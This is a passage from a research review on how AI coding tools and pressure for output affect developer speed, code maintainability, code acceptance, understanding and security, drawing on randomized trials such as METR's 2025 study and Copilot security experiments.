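Shipping early and fixing flaws later also depends on vendors releasing patches and customers installing them. Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) model how vendors respond to security flaws and find that vendors typically release patches later than would be best for society. Customers then have to install the patches. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

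### Costs that fall on outsiders

Some of the people harmed by bad software never bought it. Attackers can take over thousands of poorly protected computers and use them to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Anderson notes that a computer's owner might spend $100 to protect it, but hardly $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore describe a comparison between owning an insecure computer and polluting the air by burning coal, where the person responsible bears only part of the cost.

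Anderson's best evidence that this matters comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways, but a shortage of money or technology does not easily explain the result.

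This is the clearest case for rules or standards, although *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* finds that making vendors pay for users' losses is often inefficient.

### What holds vendors back

Vendors do suffer from some of their mistakes. In the model from *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013), bugs slow a product's spread and reduce the vendor's goodwill, and the loss of goodwill grows with both the number of bugs and the number of users. Early release also helps quality, because users' crash reports reveal faults that the vendor's testers can't reproduce. A sensible compromise is to release first to a small group, so that the vendor gets useful reports but loses little goodwill.

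Competition may push vendors to release products early, but it may also push them to fix flaws faster. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used the time vendors took to patch as a measure of quality, and found that vendors patched faster when rivals had the same flaw. Vendors in other markets who shared the flaw also affected patching times.

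A company's own maintenance bill is the most obvious restraint on shipping too early, but it may not make the company more careful. *Patching the Cloud* models a vendor that runs its software as an online service, and so pays for more of the trouble that defects cause than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. The online vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and fixes a smaller share of them, because a vendor that weighs the cost of defects sometimes does better to tolerate them. Even so, the number left after patching may still be lower than is socially efficient.

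Besker and colleagues found that managers know much less than developers about the cost of technical debt, so a company can also overlook what its own debt costs.

### Where pressure should win

If these explanations are right, pressure for output should do much more damage where faults are hidden, appear late or harm someone else than where the people who ship the code notice faults quickly and have to deal with them.

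| Result of hasty work | Who pays, and when | Expected effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A change fails the project's tests | The developer, the same day | Little |
| An update stops the shop's checkout | The shop, within minutes | Little |
| Duplicated or tangled code | Whoever edits it next year | Large |
| A review that misses faults | Colleagues and users, later | Large |
| A security hole that exposes addresses | Customers, perhaps years later | Large |

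Revert rates could therefore stay flat under an AI mandate while duplication and complexity rise. Code quality should decline less among teams that maintain their own code for years than among contractors who hand it over, even when both use the same tools and face the same targets.

AI tools could also lower quality by writing bad code, even without pressure. In that case, visible faults should increase along with hidden ones, and quality should fall about as much for developers with no deadline as for those with a tight one. If pressure is the main cause, the decline should be concentrated in faults that nobody checks for, and it should shrink when managers relax the target but keep the tool.

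## Randomized trials of how fast developers work

Whether shorter deadlines put developers under pressure depends on how much time AI tools save. Estimates from randomized trials since 2022 range from developers taking 56% less time with AI tools than without them to taking 19% more.

### Early trials, mostly of autocomplete

The most quoted result, also one of the oldest, comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), in which 95 developers tried to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 21% to 89%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). *Dear Diary* (2024), which describes a later workplace trial, reports that Copilot made no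 significant difference to how many developers finished the web server.

The task suited the tool unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that the model's training data probably contained many similar programs, and that the developers could see the tests their code had to pass. The participants came from the freelancing site Upwork, and about half of them earned less than $10,000 a year. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later study of a broader group has found a smaller gain.

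In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues ran a trial at Google that was closer to a normal working day, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). They gave 96 engineers ten files of unfamiliar code and asked them to build a service that logged messages from a made-up product and passed all the tests. Engineers in the AI group had autocomplete, a feature that adapted pasted code to the code around it, and a box where they could describe a change in words. They took about 21% less time than the other group after adjustment for experience and other factors, though the confidence interval was wide. Engineers who normally spend more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI, but that could be chance.

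The largest trials measured output instead of time. Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company each gave an autocomplete tool to a random selection of their developers for ordinary work. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the results for 4,867 developers in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and estimated that those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it.

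Results also differed between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites increases of 13–22% in weekly pull requests at Microsoft and 8–9% at Accenture. Both are below the combined figure, probably in part because they cover everyone who received access, including people who never used the tool. Since the "tasks" are pull requests, some of the increase could come from developers splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

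### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, they followed 16 experienced open-source developers through 246 tasks in their own projects. The average developer had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bug reports, feature requests and chores, aiming for tasks of two hours or less, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. On the 136 tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and asked them to report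 their time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. Because developers defined each task before the coin flip, splitting the work into more pull requests could not make AI look better.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists who read a description of the trial had predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

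The 19% figure is one of several defensible estimates. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced it from METR's public data and then calculated the effect in other ways. The 19% describes a typical task, while total hours rose by 24%. Without adjusting for task difficulty, the rise in total hours was higher, at 34%, because the tasks assigned to AI happened to look slightly longer from the start. When corrected for the small number of developers, the interval around the 19% just includes zero.

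AI could also have slowed developers on average without slowing most tasks. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. AI more likely than not slowed these developers down overall, but the exact figure is unreliable.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found support for five. The developers expected too much from AI. They already knew their projects so well that it had little to add, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the tools lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have. The tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues call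 this evidence speculative because 246 tasks are too few to divide into reliable subgroups.

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, and reviewing the results. They were also idle slightly more often.

Domenic Denicola, who took part in the trial, maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He could use AI for nine of his 19 tasks. He says Cursor's agent failed to match the project's style, even with plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, and got stuck in loops over simple formatting errors. He could have ignored the inconsistent style on a new or throwaway project, he says, but consistency matters in a codebase of a million lines, so he had to keep checking and correcting the agent's work.

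Some of the slowdown came from keeping quality up. A less conscientious developer, or one with a tighter deadline, could have finished sooner by accepting the agent's code unchanged.

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30–50 hours with it. This is evidence against the common objection that they didn't know how to use the tools. Denicola had little experience with agents but doubts that this mattered much, because he found the agent easy to learn. Inexperience may matter more in other settings. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a comparison held over two "focus days" in industry. The agent did not help developers finish more tasks or finish them faster, and their inexperience with agents was a major factor. By the second day, their AI-assisted code was more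 competitive in quality and readability, but it mostly remained behind in functionality.

A better objection is that the setting was not typical, which Becker and colleagues largely accept. The developers were experts working on old projects with strict standards, in code they knew very well. The results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The tools are also long out of date. Denicola thought running several agents at once was the best hope for saving time, but the trial was not designed to measure that.

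### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, but they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is perfect, whether or not they could use AI.

Denicola's account suggests a reason. He made a kind of game of getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little help as possible, and he enjoyed this more than typing near-identical tests. "But I don't think it was faster," he writes. Some other developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

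Developers sometimes underestimate their gains. The freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues thought they had gained about 35%, but the measured gain was 56%. Subtracting a standard amount from developers' own estimates to correct for optimism would therefore be a mistake.

A mistaken belief about speed can create pressure unintentionally. Suppose a job takes ten hours without AI. A developer who expects AI to save 24% of that time promises to finish in 7.6 hours, but if the 2025 trial's result applies, the job takes 11.9. The developer has then set a deadline that was impossible from the start. In Austin's model of deadlines, people in this situation are tempted to take a shortcut without telling anyone.

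### The follow-up that broke down

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread among developers. Its data cover 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the results.

| | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
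|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time, though METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread as a slowdown. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that present the 18% as a proven gain in productivity.

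The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks, chosen at random, without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people too. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 on his own. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group.

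For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the rest, saving 10 of 40 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only six tasks, and the measured saving falls to 2 of 24 hours, or about 8%.

Parallel agents also made working time hard to measure. While an agent spends half an hour on one task, its user often works on something unrelated. Counting that half hour makes AI look slow, while leaving it out makes AI look fast and omits the time lost switching between tasks.

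METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true time saving, and believes developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That is reasonable, but the argument is weakened by the fact that developers held back tasks because they *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a re-analysis that offers a partial check, estimates a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others, so developers seem to have had some ability, though not much, to predict where AI would help. To favour a large effect, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them unusually much, but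 the saving still came to only about 20%. That figure is a rough guess, because the tasks that nobody submitted may be unlike any in the sample.

### Estimating the saving from transcripts

If developers won't work without AI, researchers may be able to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Amy Deng of METR (2026) tried this in *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents*, using 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. Deng compared these estimates with the time each person actually spent and found that AI made the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person.

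Deng treats these numbers as a loose upper limit, for good reasons. The model's estimates were mostly higher than those of the staff themselves in a check of 34 cases, partly because it tended to count a task as successful if the user simply gave up without complaining. Staff also do many jobs with AI that they would otherwise skip. In one person's sample of eight pull requests, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. Nobody saves ten hours by having AI build a convenient little tool that they would never have spent ten hours on. (A METR survey of technical workers asks about gains in speed and gains in value separately.)

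Transcripts also don't cover the rest of the working day. If a researcher works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings, the day's output is only 2.5 times what it would have been.

Deng's measure of people's time is also biased in a way that bears directly on quality. It counts ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, so someone who spent half an hour reading the agent's code without typing a message would add nothing to the count. The method therefore misses much of the time that careful review takes, and makes careful and careless users look more alike than they are.

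The person with the largest time saving ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Deng suspects that trials built around one task at a time understate what AI can do. But the extra tasks people fit in by running several agents may be less valuable.

### Trials from later in 2026

More recent experiments have mostly avoided asking experienced developers to give up AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, randomly assigning each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately. But they did little better than the others when they later had to extend their own code without it, so the first task's results alone overstated how useful the agent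 was across both tasks.

Not every recent experiment has found that AI saves time. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) reports that Shen and Tamkin found no significant difference in completion time between developers with and without AI.

The newest trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the newer Fable 5. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the two and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

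This pilot used a single task and can't show how much either model saves compared with no AI. It does show that the choice of model can matter a great deal, so results from 2025 may not apply to current tools. The design also avoids two of the follow-up's problems. Participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI, because everyone does the same one, and they don't gain by declaring the job done early, because the score is the speed of the finished program.

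These results are hard to combine into one figure because researchers measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study uses only five.

### Faults that appear after the clock stops

In Google's trial, a task was complete once the code passed the tests, so a shortcut like pasting in a copy of the online shop's discount calculation would have counted as a quick and successful fix.

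METR's 2025 trial captured more of the time spent on repairs, because its projects had demanding reviewers and the recorded times included fixing what they found. Lijo calculates that these repairs averaged 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 minutes without, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither figure includes repairs of faults found after the merge. In the follow-up, some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed depending on whether they had used AI, so the times with and without AI may not be for equivalent work.

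Lijo proposes measuring both the time saved and the extra faults, then dividing the first by the second. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more faults per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if dealing with each extra fault later takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes. Trials of developers have rarely measured both.

Lijo also models how long a sensible person would spend checking AI's work. Let q be the chance that the work contains a fault, k the average time it takes to find one, R the time to repair it, and c the cost if it slips through. The chance of finding a fault within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), and the total expected cost is lowest when

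V = k·ln[q·(c − R)/k].

The chance that a fault slips through is then k/(c − R), which doesn't depend on q. Better AI speeds up the work without changing that chance, until the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

In the model, the person checking cares about the whole of c, but developers often bear only part of it. Suppose AI's code is faulty 20% of the time, a fault takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and one that slips through takes 600 minutes to deal with. The table compares a developer who will spend all 600 minutes with one who will spend only 60 and leave the rest to colleagues or customers.

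| | Developer bears all 600 minutes | Developer bears 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 16 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Changes that go out with a fault | 0.8% | 10% |
| Checking and repair time that a trial would record | 18 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Expected cost to everyone, including later work | 23 minutes | 64 minutes |

A task-time trial would record a saving of about 13 minutes for the second developer, even though everyone together loses about 42 minutes. Overestimating AI's reliability has a similar effect. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial summaries, 30% of which contained an error. The reviewer missed no errors when its instructions gave the true rate, but when they gave a rate of 3%, it checked far less and let errors through in 22.5% of the summaries. This result matters to any team that has one AI check another's code, though it is not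 evidence about human reviewers.

The speed trials also provide little evidence about the effects of pressure, because none was designed to vary it. Peng and colleagues asked all participants to work as quickly as possible, while METR paid developers by the hour, which gave them little reason to sacrifice quality for speed. To separate the effects of the tool and the deadline, researchers would have to vary both, for example by adding an AI tool to the kind of programming experiment that Basten and colleagues ran with students.

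## Experiments on maintainability, acceptance and understanding

Speed trials measure how long a developer takes to finish a task. Other experiments test whether a colleague can extend the resulting code, whether a project's maintainers would accept it, and whether its author can explain it. Developers new to the code seem to extend AI-assisted code about as easily as code written without AI. But maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests, and people who use AI tend to understand their own code less well.

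### Can a colleague extend the code?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett et al., 2025) is the most direct test of maintainability. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a recipe-search website with about 2,500 lines of Java. In the first phase, some participants added a feature, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. In the second, 75 other participants each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI.

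| Result of the second phase | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending other code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average Code Health (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of lines that the tests run (median) | 70% | 70% |
| Developers' rating of their own productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Times varied so much that the confidence interval for the 37-minute gap in AI's favour runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. AI-assisted code could therefore take a fifth longer to extend without the trial detecting it. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 developers for this phase, and with 75 they could reliably detect only large effects. The result is good evidence that AI assistance did not make this code much harder to extend, but it does not rule out a small or moderate harm.

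Much of the recorded time also had little to do with the code. Many participants were new to Java or had not used it for years, and many struggled to set up their tools. One developer, whose recorded time was an hour and a half, thought the actual change had taken less than five minutes.

The author's skill seemed to matter more than the tool. When a regular AI user had written the first feature with AI, the extended code scored about 0.10 points higher on Code Health, but an advanced Java programmer in that role raised the score by 0.16 compared with a beginner. (Borg, like Tornhill, works for CodeScene.)

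Adding one feature to one small application is a narrow test of maintainability. A newcomer can read the relevant code in an afternoon, and the second task closely resembled the first, since both added a way to filter recipes. Duplicated code usually causes problems much later, so the result doesn't conflict with the growth in complexity that researchers have found in real projects after developers adopted AI.

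The first phase does contain some warning signs. New duplicated code appeared in 23% of the AI-assisted solutions and 11% of the others, though participants had mostly chosen their own way of working, so this difference may come from the people rather than the tool. Four AI users also added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The largest solution had 10,788 new lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library. It received the second-highest Code Health score of the phase, even though it left several times as much code to maintain.

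The participants were also in no hurry. They were volunteers working at home, with deliberately vague instructions about quality, and one spent 13 hours on the second task. The study is therefore weak evidence about AI-assisted code written to meet an output target, because its participants had time to tidy up their code.

### Would maintainers accept it?

AI companies often report their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's change passes the project's automated tests. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers of such projects would accept the agents' changes.

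Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which were which. They either accepted each change or asked for more work.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had previously been merged. Reviewers differ in their standards, and in this study they could not run the tests themselves. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided the AI acceptance rates by it.

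Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues and maintainers would accept 24 of its changes, a raw gap of 36 points. Dividing 24 by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 35%, which shrinks the gap to 25 points. In METR's actual results, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

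The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error does not account for this. In the example, that range would put the gap between 16 and 30 points, which is still substantial. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points at the machine-learning library scikit-learn to 43 at the testing tool pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the 43-point gap may partly reflect that person's strictness.

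Maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other code, and some because they did not properly fix the issue. Failures to fix the issue are the most worrying, because the tests had missed them. Poor code quality accounted for a larger share of the rejections among the more capable models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because most of the additional changes that passed worked but were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

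The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the change. With the same feedback, an agent might fix many complaints about style in minutes. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code.

But lack of polish doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being ready to merge. Even when METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were about half their test scores. About 85% of the human changes reached 80%. METR had also made the task easier by telling maintainers to overlook missing tests. And even if an agent fixes its work after a round of comments, someone has to write those comments.

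The models are now old; the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The human versions of these changes averaged only about 17 lines. METR found weak signs that test scores were rising faster than acceptance, but the trend was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at release. The figure of one half therefore applies to agents from 2024 and 2025 working without feedback, and current agents may do much better.

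Passing the tests is a lower standard than passing review, but a team under pressure to merge more pull requests can easily start treating the two as equal.

### Do authors understand their own code?

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 people two programming tasks, one to do with AI and one without, and up to 75 minutes for each. Most were students, but 14 were professional developers and 8 were researchers. OpenAI's o1 model then generated questions about each person's code, such as where the program calculates how long a game lasted. Participants answered without AI, but could look at their code.

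People got much more done with AI. Their median score for completeness was 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. But the median share of questions they answered correctly was 87.5% with AI, compared with 100% without it. After adjusting for the task, experience and other factors, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 11.

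The loss was greatest where AI helped most. On a task that involved writing tests from scratch, master's students averaged 55% correct answers with AI and 93% without, though only 12 students did this task. Bachelor's students showed almost no difference. For professionals and researchers alone, the estimated effect was similar to the overall one but too imprecise to rule out no effect. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about students but only suggestive about working developers.

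The participants also had more code to explain when they used AI. By a crude calculation, someone who completes 84% of a task with AI and can explain 87.5% of the result has working code they understand for about 73% of the task, compared with 35% for someone who completes 35% without AI and can explain all of it. But the AI user also has code for about 11% of the task that nobody can explain. Whether the extra working code justifies this depends on how long the software will last.

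Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked at learning instead in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. The library was new to all of them. Half had access to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members did not finish the second task.

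Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
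| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious may have asked better questions. Still, people who asked only about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. Shen and Tamkin had told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. Under those conditions, delegating is the sensible choice for anyone who doesn't expect to need the knowledge later.

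Participants in the trial had to question a chat assistant and put its answers into their own code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require less thought from the user. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, nor did it test whether the gap lasts beyond the day of the quiz.

Some longer-term evidence comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of replacing practice with AI tended to gain skill more slowly, except among those linked to the teams at two elite programming contests. The study did not assign users to practise with or without AI, so differences in motivation could also explain the pattern.

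### Cognitive debt

Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, describes a student team building a product for an entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, the students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

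She calls this cognitive debt: "Technical debt lives in the code; cognitive debt lives in developers' minds". The idea builds on the computer scientist Peter Naur's argument that a program includes both its source code and a theory, held by the people who work on it, of what the program does, how it does it and how they can change it. A team can lose that theory even if the code doesn't change.

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey's fuller account, treats cognitive debt as a property of the team. Developers must together understand the system well enough to change it safely, though no one of them has to understand all of it. Developers who write code by hand, even badly, have to form some idea of how it works, but those who accept generated code can skip that step. If the team has also failed to record its goals and reasons, which Storey calls intent debt, neither people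 nor agents can easily recover them later.

The comparison with a loan works fairly well here. The interest is the extra time and risk of every change, and the principal is the time it would take people to learn the code. Agents can make technical debt much easier to reduce by rewriting bad code, but they do far less to speed up human learning, though they may help somewhat. In a follow-up post, Storey suggests that deliberate use of AI could make a team's thinking more visible, but warns that AI-written documentation can make a team look as if it understands a system when it doesn't.

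Cognitive debt is a plausible idea, but so far it has little direct evidence. The story of the student team is an anecdote, with no comparable team working without AI. The experiments on understanding tested individuals within hours of writing the code, not teams after months of work. Storey's warning signs, such as reluctance to change the code or dependence on one or two people who know it, are also common in old projects that never used AI. Storey herself asks how researchers could measure the debt.

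Among other remedies, she proposes that at least one person fully understand each AI-written change before it ships. This is sensible, but reading and understanding a change can take up much of the time that AI saved in writing it. A manager who counts merged pull requests would see the delay but not the improved understanding.

### How all three findings can hold

Suppose the developer at the online shop uses an agent to add loyalty points. The code is tidy, and a new colleague later adds an expiry date in an afternoon, as she could have done with handwritten code. A strict reviewer would still have rejected the original change, because it calculates discounts itself instead of using the shop's existing function. The developer also can't say what happens to the points when a customer returns an item, because he never had to decide that himself.

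The experiments also tested different kinds of work. The people using AI in *Echoes of AI* could correct its output before handing it over, while METR's agents worked alone and got no feedback. Borg and colleagues judged the code by how easily someone could add one more feature to a small application. METR's maintainers judged whether a change belonged in a large project they would have to look after for years.

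The most important limitation of *Echoes of AI* is that it could not detect any loss of understanding by the code's original authors, because the developers in its second phase had never seen the code before, whether or not AI had helped to write it. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to bring the original authors back months later and ask them to change their own code. The closest evidence so far is the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, in which students who had built a game with an agent lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the game without one.

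Many developers will still have an agent when they return to their code. Martin-Lopez and colleagues accept that detailed knowledge of the code may matter less if agents take over debugging and maintenance. People would then mainly have to notice when an agent has made a mistake. That depends heavily on debugging, the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind.

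## Security flaws in AI-written code

Security flaws are among the hardest mistakes to notice because the software still works for everyone who uses it as intended. Suppose the online shop has an agent build a page where customers can look up their past orders. The agent also writes a test in which a customer logs in, opens one of her orders and sees the right items, and the test passes. But the code never checks that an order belongs to the customer requesting it, so she could also read a stranger's order, including his name and address.

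Functional tests check that software does what it should, but nobody thought to test whether this page turns away people who shouldn't see it. Reading the code may not help much either, because every line is correct and the fault is a missing check. To catch it, the reviewer has to ask who else might open the page. With ten more pull requests waiting, she may not, and no customer will complain about a page that works. If pressure for output does the most damage where faults are hidden and harm someone else, it should do a lot of damage to security.

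### Early tests of Copilot

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested a preview version of Copilot. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that a naive completion would contain a well-known weakness, and collected up to 25 of Copilot's completions for each. They checked the resulting 1,689 programs with an automatic scanner where possible and by hand otherwise, and found that about 40% were vulnerable.

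One explanation for these flaws is that a language model produces the most likely continuation of the code before it, which may not be the best one. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of MD5, which programmers once widely used to protect passwords. Cryptographers have since broken it, but it remains in plenty of public code, so models learn to suggest it.

The 40% figure covers situations that Pearce and colleagues picked because a mistake was easy, so it can't be applied to all AI-written code. They also didn't check whether the programs worked. Sandoval and colleagues report that another team found certain weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to a standard set of ordinary programming problems. Copilot also improved, with the insecure share falling from 36.5% to 27.3% in a 2023 replication cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*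 (2024).

People can reject or correct a bad suggestion, so researchers then tested programmers working with AI. Two randomized experiments from 2022 are often cited as conflicting evidence. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues found that people with AI wrote significantly less secure code than those without it. Sandoval and colleagues found little difference.

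| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47, mostly students: 33 with AI and 14 without | 58 students |
| Work | Five short security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | 11 functions of one shopping-list program in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| AI tool | A separate window for questions, with answers to copy across | Autocomplete in the code editor |
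| Result | Insecure answers more common with AI on four of the five tasks | Critical security bugs at most 10% more common with AI |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments overlap only in C, and Perry and colleagues found mixed effects on their one C task. Their other tasks, such as encrypting a message or restricting access to files, often depend on knowing a rule, and someone who doesn't know it has little choice but to trust the assistant. Security bugs in C are usually mistakes in handling memory, which people often make without AI. In the programs that AI users wrote for Sandoval and colleagues, 63% of the bugs began in code the users had typed and 36% in suggestions they had accepted.

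The students in *Lost at C* also had two weeks and a set of basic functional tests, and they saw AI code as suggestions while they typed, instead of copying in a finished answer. These conditions probably made careful work easier. Neither study varied the deadline, so they can't show whether it made the difference. Both samples were small, and only 58 of the 105 students who signed up for *Lost at C* completed code that could be analysed, which could have skewed its results. If AI kept weaker programmers from giving up, for example, the AI group would have ended up with more of them, and AI would look riskier than it was.

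Perry and colleagues also found that people with an AI assistant were more likely to believe their code was secure. This finding matters more for work under pressure, because someone who believes their code is secure has little reason to spend an hour checking it.

### Agents and whole features

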